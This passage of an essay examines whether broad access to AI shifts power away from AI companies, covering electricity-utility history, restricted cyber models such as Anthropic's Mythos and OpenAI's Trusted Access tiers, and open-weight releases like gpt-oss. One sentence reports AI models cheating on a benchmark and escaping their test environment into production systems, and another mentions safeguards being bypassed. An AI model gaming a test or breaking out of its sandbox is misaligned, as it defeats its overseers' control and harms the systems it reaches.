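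The republican view allows restrictions. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. But the people under a restriction must be able to hold whoever imposes it to account. By this test, the clinics whose association could veto changes to the rules were freer than a clinic with a friendly supplier and no veto, even if both could do the same things with the model.

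### When everyone gets the same tool

The landlord can use ChatGPT too, which may reduce what the tenant gains from free legal advice. Power over others is relative, so a tool that makes everyone more capable may leave the balance of power unchanged.

In a formula from the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning a contest equals its share of the total effort. Suppose a company puts 90 units of effort into a dispute over new regulations and a consumer group puts in 10. The company has a 90% chance of winning. If AI multiplies both efforts by ten, they become 900 and 100, and the company's chance is still 90%. If AI instead adds 90 units to each side, the efforts become 180 and 100, and the company's chance falls to 64%. Equal access therefore narrows the gap in their chances if AI adds a similar amount to each side's effort, but leaves it unchanged if AI multiplies the effect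 of the money, data and staff each side already has. If the company uses a better model than the one it sells, it gains more than its opponents do.

In an interview in *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* about OpenAI, compares AI companies to the British East India Company. Hao says the company's trade in India generally benefited both sides at first. It slowly turned its economic leverage into political leverage, until it could act as it liked while other people bore the consequences. She expects AI companies to follow a similar path through their deals with governments. The comparison shows that two parties can both gain from a relationship while one gains power over the other. It is less reliable as a forecast, because the East India Company also had a private army, which grew to more than 200,000 men.

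Hao also describes people affected by AI companies who are not their customers. Kenyan workers for a contractor, Sama, read violent and sexual text for about $2 an hour so that OpenAI could build a content filter. In Chile, residents spent years fighting a Google data centre that would have drawn on one of the country's few public water supplies during a drought. A chat account would not have given either group much bargaining power. Hao wants people to use their control over what AI companies need, including data, labour, land, energy and water. On this view, people gain power over a company mainly by being able to refuse it something, and using its products more doesn't make them more able to refuse.

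Brennan and colleagues similarly write that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us", and that employers, banks and public agencies use it to make decisions about people who can't opt out. A free chatbot could help a loan applicant write a complaint, but the applicant still has no right to know why the bank's software refused the loan.

The relative-power argument is weaker where a person needs only a certain level of ability. A lease protects a tenant who can read it, even if the landlord reads twice as fast. Much of what people do with AI also isn't competitive, such as learning biology to understand an illness. One customer can't win a dispute with OpenAI, but a few million might, and cheap tools could help them organise. The Chilean campaigners organised with leaflets and public meetings.

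### What happened with electricity

At an infrastructure conference in Washington in March 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that intelligence would become a utility like electricity or water, which people would buy "from us on a meter" and use for whatever they wanted, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026). Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* (2026) reports critics' worry that schools, workplaces and governments will come to depend on systems that private companies own, a worry much like the one Americans had about electricity a century ago.

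In the 1920s, private companies supplied most American electricity, and they were being bought up by holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. A few investors could control large power companies with little money by stacking several holding companies on top of one another. Suppose a power company had $100 million of assets, half paid for with bonds and half with voting shares. About $25 million would buy half the voting shares, and so control of the company. If a holding company financed that $25 million in the same way, about $6.25 million would buy control of the holding company. With one more layer on top, less than $1.6 million would be enough to control the original $100 million. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned industry.

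Altman and Pachocki set their story of a rural town getting electricity in this same decade, when such a town might well have got its power through a holding company. Around 1910, Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity supply, connected small towns north of the city to one large system and showed that this made round-the-clock service affordable. He cut prices to attract customers and later sold many of them shares, which usually gave them little say in running the business. The industry's concentration helped bring electricity to more people, who in turn helped pay for further concentration.

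State commissions already regulated local prices, but they had little power over a parent company in another state, which could charge its own power companies inflated fees and leave their customers to pay. Insull's group collapsed in 1932, and many thousands of small investors lost their savings. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which made the holding companies register with the federal stock market regulator and in most cases shrink to a single connected regional system. A Senate inquiry found that utilities had paid for large numbers of telegrams opposing the bill, some in the names of people who knew nothing about them. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

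In the mid-1930s about nine in ten city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did, because private utilities thought lines to scattered farmhouses would never be profitable. In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration to lend money for building them. Private utilities borrowed little of it, and most went to cooperatives, whose members owned the lines and elected the board with one vote each. By the early 1950s about nine in ten farms had power. The cooperatives often bought electricity wholesale from private companies, so farmers controlled the delivery of power more than its production.

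Electricity customers gained some control through legislation and public loans, 53 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. Using electricity had not been enough on its own. Still, people who relied on electric light, and farmers who could see it in the nearest town, had good reason to vote for reform. This gives some support to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, which claims that a society learns to govern a technology by living with it, though in this case it learned slowly.

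The comparison with electricity overstates AI companies' power in one way and understates it in another. A household in 1930 had one set of wires and could not change supplier, while a ChatGPT user can open an account with a rival in minutes. But an electricity company, unlike an AI company, did not know what its customers were discussing and could not influence what they concluded.

Published critics have made little use of the history of the holding companies and cooperatives, and none of OpenAI's better-known critics seems to have compared it with the company's story about electricity. RoboRhythms, a technology blog, responded to Altman's remark about meters by noting that electricity became one of the most tightly regulated industries in every developed country.

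### Logic and fact

Part of the critics' case holds regardless of the evidence. The owner of a hosted model keeps control of it by definition. It is also logically possible for many people to use something that only a few control, and for everyone to gain without the gap between them narrowing. These points are enough to refute the claim that access alone keeps power from concentrating in AI companies.

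To show that AI companies have too much power, critics need to show more than that users do not share control. They also need evidence that users can't easily move to an equally good rival, that law and contracts do little to restrain the supplier, or that AI adds most to the power of those who are already powerful. Pettit's objection depends on the first two claims and on the value judgement that power over people matters even when its holder will probably never use it. Someone who rejects that judgement could still distrust OpenAI, but would first want to know how the company is likely to behave.

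## The case for limiting access to the strongest models

Some people worry that access to a very capable model could give some users too much power. They would let defenders have such a model first, or sell it only to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Critics who want the public to share in control mostly have a different concern, that access doesn't give people enough power.

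### Why defenders might go first

The clearest case is software security. Every large program contains mistakes, and some let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. A model that is good at finding these mistakes helps both the programmer who wants to fix them and the criminal who wants to exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find the vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from either.

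The programmer needs more time than the criminal, who can stop after finding one usable flaw. The programmer has to find as many flaws as possible, write fixes that don't break anything else, and get everyone who runs the software to install them. If both get the model on the same day, the criminal may well finish first.

How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people repair software. Suppose defenders fix 20% of the remaining serious flaws each month. Then 64% are left after two months and 26% after six. If they fix only 5% each month, 90% are left after two months and 74% after six. A model that finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them doesn't improve these figures much.

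The number of users matters most when a single user could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each user of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. With 10,000 users, the chance that at least one does so is about 1%. With a million users the chance is 63%, and with ten million a catastrophe is nearly certain.

This argument assumes that the model lets attackers do something they can't already do with other tools, and that the company can tell defenders from attackers. If anyone could download an equally good model next week, the restriction would give defenders a one-week head start.

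### Early arguments against openness

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch that December, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked OpenAI's plan to give its technology away. He imagined well-meaning people in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invented a bomb that anyone could build from car parts and posted the instructions to every household. In his story, a badly assembled bomb destroys one hemisphere, and the other is destroyed within a week.

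Alexander doubted that anyone could control the first superintelligence, whereas Altman and Musk had talked about a villain who might use AI for evil. Alexander described a race between Dr Good, who tests a system until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr Good has time to test only if he is ahead. If he publishes his work as he goes, the most careless developer can decide when the system is switched on, because Dr Amoral can download the work and skip the tests.

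Alexander accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from unimpressive to superhuman in about a month. He thought monopoly was a much smaller danger, noting that Microsoft had once seemed unstoppable before Apple and Google overtook it. AI has since improved very fast, but over years and at several companies at once, which is closer to the conditions under which he thought openness was reasonable. His worry about control remains, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superhuman system would do what its makers intended.

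The essay reached OpenAI's leaders, and Sutskever's January 2016 email about not sharing the science was a reply to a message recommending it. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes, Sutskever accepted that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted open-source AI and opposed secret, large-scale projects, replied to the essay in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. If so, the careless person to worry about is a rich rival, because the plans are of little use without a data centre.

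The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness does limit a leading company's power but makes the race to develop AI more dangerous. He used "openness" mainly to mean the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and research findings. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test a safety mechanism after the rest of its system works. If a rival is three months behind, the leader can't pause without losing its lead. It also can't easily accept a safety measure that makes its system much slower. But Bostrom agreed with Musk that closer competition makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits.

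Bostrom was less convinced that many AIs would keep one another in check, because AIs built from the same published code might share the same flaw. He also worried about technologies that favour attack over defence. If engineering a destructive organism became cheap while protection stayed prohibitively expensive, someone in a world with many independent actors would eventually release one, perhaps by accident or as blackmail.

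Both writers were discussing the publication of research. Using ChatGPT doesn't teach people how to build it, so the writers' arguments about racing apply only weakly to hosted access. Bostrom's argument about attack and defence applies much more directly, because an attacker needs only the model's answers.

### The dispute over Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other AI developers to reach the same level before long, and thought some of them would not be careful.

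Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Willison (2026) supported the decision to limit access the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

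*OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (Axios, 2026) describes a 12 April memo to staff in which OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of relying on fear and limits on access, and of thinking that control of AI belongs with a "small group of elites". Dresser argued that OpenAI would win with a more positive message about putting in safeguards and expanding access. The memo also celebrated demand from Amazon's customers and accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue, so it was at least partly meant to motivate people selling against a competitor.

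Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic, because it encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety. He assumed Dresser was sincere but said Dresser's description of Anthropic's message was wrong. The evidence supports him, since Anthropic said in its announcement that the eventual goal was to let users deploy models of this class safely and at scale. Dresser also conflated using a model with controlling it, since OpenAI would control its models just as completely if it sold them to everyone.

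Altman similarly accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing on the Core Memory podcast on 21 April, and said some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He had a point about the marketing, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to release also advertises its power. But the flaws were real whatever the motive, and the maintainers of OpenBSD and the other programs that Anthropic gave as examples had already patched them.

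By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic now expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

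A week later Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it came with safeguards to stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Selected partners received a separate version, Mythos 5, which according to *Behold Mythos!* Anthropic had not designed to be safe for general use. Fable cost 60% less per token than the price Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out.

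Anthropic released Fable only nine weeks after calling such a model too risky to release, which made it easy to conclude that it had exaggerated the risk. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the Stratechery analyst Ben Thompson sympathised with the cynics, though he could also believe that the cautious rollout was justified. The nine weeks alone don't show that Anthropic exaggerated, because the partners' head start had to end at some point and the public still didn't get the version they had. The week between Anthropic's statement about safeguards and the release is harder to explain. Perhaps the engineers finished sooner than expected, or perhaps Anthropic lowered its standard. Soon after the release, someone found a way around some of the safeguards, and the US government stepped in. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws.

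The 10,000 flaws are also incomplete evidence that the head start worked, because the next capable model can still find any that haven't been fixed. Anthropic itself said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now held defenders back more than finding them did.

### OpenAI's own restrictions

OpenAI was running its own restricted programme while its executives were criticising Anthropic. It had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before the Mythos announcement, to put its most capable models "in the hands of defenders first". Two days after Dresser's memo, it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security requests, only for customers in the highest tiers.

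OpenAI described this as democratised access. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that OpenAI would rely on identity checks and objective criteria. A small security firm has a better chance of getting access this way than through Anthropic's hand-picked list of partners. The criteria make OpenAI's decisions more predictable, but those decisions are no less centralised, because OpenAI still writes the criteria.

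On 30 April, nine days after his podcast appearance, Altman announced another restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for what he called "critical cyber defenders", as Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels:

| Level | Who gets it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard safeguards |
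| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals for work such as reviewing code and studying malicious software |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure | Fewest refusals, including for authorised tests of a system's defences, with stricter checks on the user |

The third level was mainly more permissive than the others, not more capable. So that spring OpenAI sold the same underlying model to everyone and withheld some of its answers, while Anthropic withheld the whole model, even from a chemist or a novelist who had no interest in security. After Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners, its arrangement looked much like OpenAI's.

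Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI also held back a whole model, Astra, after it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. Meanwhile, the company gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber. A version of Astra has since gone on sale. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* (2026) reports that on one test of security requests, the standard GPT-5.6 answered 1.5%, a version for one group of vetted users about 2%, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. Passing a background check therefore does little for a defender who needs answers that only the most permissive model gives. Members also have to accept continuous monitoring, sign a binding agreement and, since September, log in with a hardware key.

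Anthropic moved in the other direction in October, when it let security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access and transferred the original Glasswing members into one of them. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber with stricter guardrails against misuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Security researchers now seek access from either company in roughly the same way, by submitting an application that the company may reject.

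### Who gets the head start

When an AI company restricts access to a model, it decides who deserves protection. Amazon and Google, two of Glasswing's launch partners, had also invested in Anthropic. An innocent explanation for their inclusion is that a large part of the world's software runs on their computers. Still, a cloud company that can repair its systems months before its competitors gains a valuable advantage, and the competitors have nobody to appeal to.

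Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. If only a couple of hundred organisations can have the model, it is sensible to choose them by how many people an attack could affect. But this puts small suppliers last, including the one that wrote the farming-town clinic's record system. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to eventually need the most advanced tools.

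OpenAI makes choices like these too. In September, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services. Later that month, OpenAI offered its security models to the government of Ukraine, whose hospitals and power grid face persistent Russian attacks. Few of OpenAI's American customers would object, but deciding which government in a war gets better defences is normally a matter of foreign policy.

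Safety restrictions can also spread to cases where they benefit the company. When Anthropic released Fable, it made the model less effective for customers developing their own frontier models, without telling them. Anthropic said it did this because rivals might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, and it expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It then dropped the secrecy, and Fable now openly passes such requests to a weaker model. Thompson took the episode as evidence that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. The facts don't require that conclusion, but customers could not detect the original restriction and were able to object only because Anthropic disclosed it.

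Restricted access can benefit far more people than those who have it. A repaired browser protects everyone who uses it, including people who have never heard of Mythos. Similarly, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets vetted security firms use its models in the products they sell, so their customers can benefit without being vetted themselves. Seger and colleagues had this arrangement in mind for drug discovery. It protects ordinary people but gives them no more say than they had before.

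OpenAI's argument that many capable users make a society more resilient is strongest when defenders can act as fast as attackers. In software, that depends on repairs, so there is a good case for giving defenders a head start when a model first becomes much better than anything attackers have. The case weakens as other models catch up. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives the reply from supporters of downloadable models that criminals will get them regardless and honest people need them for defence. Once a comparable model is free to download, vetting mostly slows down honest users. Defenders were already complaining in August that frontier models refused too many of their requests.

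Somebody has to decide when a restriction should end, and a company that profits from the restriction or the release is not an ideal judge. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Anthropic was still running the programme itself when it opened its new tiers in October.

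## What downloadable models transfer, and what OpenAI's 2025 release gave away

A company can't withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded. Supporters of open-weight models therefore argue that only downloads let people control AI as well as use it. If the developer tightens its rules or goes bankrupt, anyone with a copy can still run and alter it.

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were cheating on a benchmark broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. The closed models' safeguards were probably working as designed, since a record of an attack looks a lot like instructions for one. When a hosted model refuses a task, the customer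 has to ask the company for an exemption, while someone with the weights can retrain the model until it does the work.

Open weights can also help people who never download anything. Any firm with suitable computers can host a copy, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices can get a nearly identical model from another. A closed model usually has one seller, or a few approved by the developer.

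But this control covers only the copy, so how much power a download takes from a company depends on how the model compares with the ones the company keeps private. OpenAI's 2025 release can be judged by that comparison.

### What OpenAI released

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists them at 117 billion and 21 billion weights. Both are mixture-of-experts models, meaning each uses only a small fraction of its weights at a time.

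A language model passes each fragment of text through a stack of layers. An ordinary model uses every weight in every layer for every fragment. In a mixture of experts, most of each layer is divided into separate blocks called experts. A small component called the router scores each expert for the current fragment, and only the few with the highest scores process it. The layer then adds up their results, counting those with higher scores more heavily. The name is a little misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to law and another to chemistry. What each expert handles is determined by training and is often hard to interpret.

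The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 128 experts in each, and uses four experts per layer for each fragment, so only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights are active at once. At two operations per active weight, a fragment takes about 10 billion operations, whereas using all the weights would take 234 billion. The smaller model has 24 layers with 32 experts in each, also uses four at a time, and has 3.6 billion active weights.

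This design saves computation but not memory, because the next fragment may need any of the experts. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, the larger model would fill 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of the weights in about four bits each, which cuts the total to roughly 60 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops have.

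The clinic in the farming town could therefore have run the smaller model on a laptop, though the letters it wrote might have disappointed the doctors. OpenAI trained both models on mostly English text and kept the data private, so the clinic's programmer could not check how much of it was Somali.

OpenAI released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard free-software licence. Anyone can use, alter, sell or pass on the models without paying, even as part of a competing product, as long as they keep the licence notices. OpenAI can't take back the copyright permission. Meta had kept more control over its Llama models by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

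Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* notes that OpenAI withheld the training code and data, probably because a rival could have used them to work out how its technology was made. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, cites the analyst Dylan Patel, who said OpenAI had deliberately built the models from publicly known components. Competitors therefore learned little about how to build OpenAI's best models. But researchers could read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which OpenAI's hosted models don't show in full. OpenAI had avoided training this text directly so that outsiders could study whether reading it helps catch misbehaviour.

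### Two days before GPT-5

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, one of its smaller hosted models, on the main reasoning tests, and that gpt-oss-20b did about as well as the older o3-mini. The larger model equalled or beat o4-mini at competitive programming, general problem solving and using software tools, and beat it on health questions and competition mathematics. Goldman notes that OpenAI declined to publish comparisons with Chinese open-weight models.

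Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. Its scores are less flattering:

| Model | Released in 2025 | Access | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 31 January | Hosted | 141.6 |
| o4-mini | 16 April | Hosted | 146.9 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 25 July | Open weights | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August | Open weights | 140.8 |
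| GPT-5 nano | 7 August | Hosted | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 August | Hosted | 145.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | Hosted | 150.0 |

The plausible range for gpt-oss-120b is about 135 to 148, so it may really have matched o4-mini. On the central estimate, though, it was level with o3-mini, which was six months old, and with the smallest GPT-5 model, which OpenAI began selling two days later. Alibaba had already given away a better model. GPT-5 was nine points ahead of gpt-oss-120b, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months after GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much computation to train as gpt-oss-120b, although it labels the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

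OpenAI gave up some control over prices at the cheap end of its range, because anyone could now use the model it released to undercut it, but customers who wanted the best model available still had to rent access to it.

OpenAI had a safety reason for stopping there. Before the release, it retrained gpt-oss-120b on biology and hacking data, as an attacker might. The model still fell short of the "high" capability level in OpenAI's safety policy, and this result informed the decision to publish. But OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having reached that level in biology, so GPT-5 would have failed the same test. Unless someone invents safeguards that survive retraining, a company that follows this policy can give away control only of models well below its best.

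### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presented the release as part of an effort to keep AI "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few". Start-ups and developers had also been asking for models they could adapt, run on their own premises and use with full control of their data, according to Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI also faced competition, and after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Altman had admitted that the company was "on the wrong side of history" over openness.

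OpenAI also wanted to spread American technology. It wrote that offering the models to governments would help the world build AI on "US-led rails", and that powerful open models would give "swing states" a reason to choose democratic AI over autocratic AI. It described widely used models as a form of soft power, because the country that makes them shapes the standards others follow.

If OpenAI is right about soft power, giving away weights also gains influence for the company that releases them, which is in tension with the wish to keep power out of the hands of the few. Developers learn the model's input format, build tools around it and then find that company's next model the easiest to adopt. OpenAI made gpt-oss compatible with one of its own programming interfaces and recommended its hosted models to anyone who needed images or built-in tools. Still, this influence is much weaker than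 being able to switch a service off, because a ministry that runs gpt-oss on its own computers can change to another model whenever it is willing to do the work.

The OpenAI team behind the models called them an experiment and told reporters that the company would be more likely to release other open models if many people used these. In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of each model retrained to sort content according to a written policy. It does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor, since its list of autumn 2026 releases includes several versions of GPT-6 and an image generator but no open-weight language model. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* shows that OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to test its own chip in August 2026. This is weaker evidence that there was no successor, because an old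 and familiar model is convenient for comparing chips.

Use of the models is hard to measure because nobody has to report running a downloaded copy. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, provides a partial indicator. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights. Chinese companies had made seven of those eight, so at most one was OpenAI's. OpenAI's open models may well do better on private laptops and servers, which OpenRouter doesn't track.

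### Chips, data and distribution

Some critics of the big AI companies think that even a generous release changes little. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argue that companies use the word "open" loosely and often as marketing. A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. West also co-wrote *Artificial Power*.

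Their argument starts from free software. Anyone with an ordinary computer can change a free program, rebuild it and share the result, so publishing the code gives users considerable control. Building a large AI model takes far more. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, they write that AI takes specialised and expensive resources, which are "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". These include chips, data centres and the labour of collecting and cleaning data. So even when a model is completely open, anyone who wants to build the next one still depends on the same few suppliers.

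Widder and colleagues add that openness can strengthen the company that shares its technology. Their examples include PyTorch, free software that began at Meta and is used to build AI models. When most researchers use PyTorch, Meta can easily fit their improvements into its own systems, and its new recruits already know how to work with those systems.

The launch of gpt-oss partly bears them out. OpenAI's partners for distributing the models included Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, as well as Ollama and llama.cpp, free programs that let people run models at home. Nvidia helped make the models run well on its chips. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open-weight releases came with a full account of the training data. In its survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of computing among their main difficulties with open models, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough.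 There are exceptions, such as a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

One reply is that running a model is much less concentrated than making one. The owner of a data centre can charge for computing, but it has competitors and can't easily dictate what a customer's copy does. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, an independent company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion fragments of text a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The months don't match, and the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT, but the comparison still suggests that independent hosting is a substantial business.

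More companies have also learned to make strong models since Widder and colleagues wrote in 2023. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and by Epoch AI's estimates it took less than a tenth of the computation to train. Even that is far more computation than most universities and small countries can obtain. The critique holds up well for the AI industry as a whole, which open weights have not made small or local. It is less persuasive about OpenAI, because a developer can stop relying on OpenAI and still depend on Nvidia.

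### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download. The Trump administration began considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The signers argued that open weights keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". With open weights, companies compete to host and adapt models as well as to develop them, and customers don't get locked in to one provider or lose what they have built on a model. The signers conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they wrote that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates "single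 points of failure".

OpenAI was not one of the original 25 signers but joined over the following weekend, as did Google, according to Axios. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers by 2 August. OpenAI thus signed a warning about leaving critical technology with "a few providers", though it is one of those providers. The signers asked the government to fund shared resources and avoid premature restrictions, but signing didn't commit any of them to publish a model.

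OpenAI's signature is still meaningful, because a ban might have helped the company in the short run. Axios observed that cheap open models could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests another motive for signing, that OpenAI didn't want the government deciding which models companies may offer. The month before, the administration had in effect forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before releasing one of its own. Nvidia's interest was simpler, because every additional model creates demand for chips.

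Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei wrote that he opposed a ban, which he considered protectionist and ineffective, but he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He preferred limits on chip exports to China, safety tests for both open and closed models, and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the answers of American models, a technique known as distillation. The letter had defended distillation as a normal research method but accepted that some uses are unlawful. Limits on chips and distillation could slow Chinese developers considerably without forbidding anyone to download a model.

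By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

### How close open models are

Researchers usually express the gap as the time an open model takes to match a closed model's score. Epoch AI put the average delay at about three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026. Hugging Face (2026) published a newer estimate on 30 November, which 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reports as two to five months. These figures cover only the closed models on sale and leave out any stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

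The delay varies a lot with the kind of work. On the ranking that Mozilla reproduced on 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, with the best open model three points behind the leader. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work at a computer's command line, and OpenAI's Sol scored 88.8. On professional tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a text of a million fragments, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

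Open models are also weaker at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them six to seven months behind closed models, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai leading the open ones. Closed models improve so fast that matching one from six or seven months ago is enough to worry people who want to limit access.

The difference in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the delay between them stays the same. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla estimates from these data that open models are about 4.4 months behind, and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If a closed model can handle a 12-hour task, an open one can handle a task of about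 seven hours. If the doubling time fell to two months and the delay stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 2^(4.4/2), or about 4.6, and the open model could handle a task of only about 2.6 hours.

The opposite could also happen, since open models were improving faster in Mozilla's data, where the length of the tasks they could complete doubled every 3.9 months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models won't keep up in every area, but says it is unclear where the balance will settle. How much the difference matters to a customer depends on the job. The clinic wouldn't notice whether a model could handle seven-hour tasks or twelve-hour ones, because a letter takes ten minutes.

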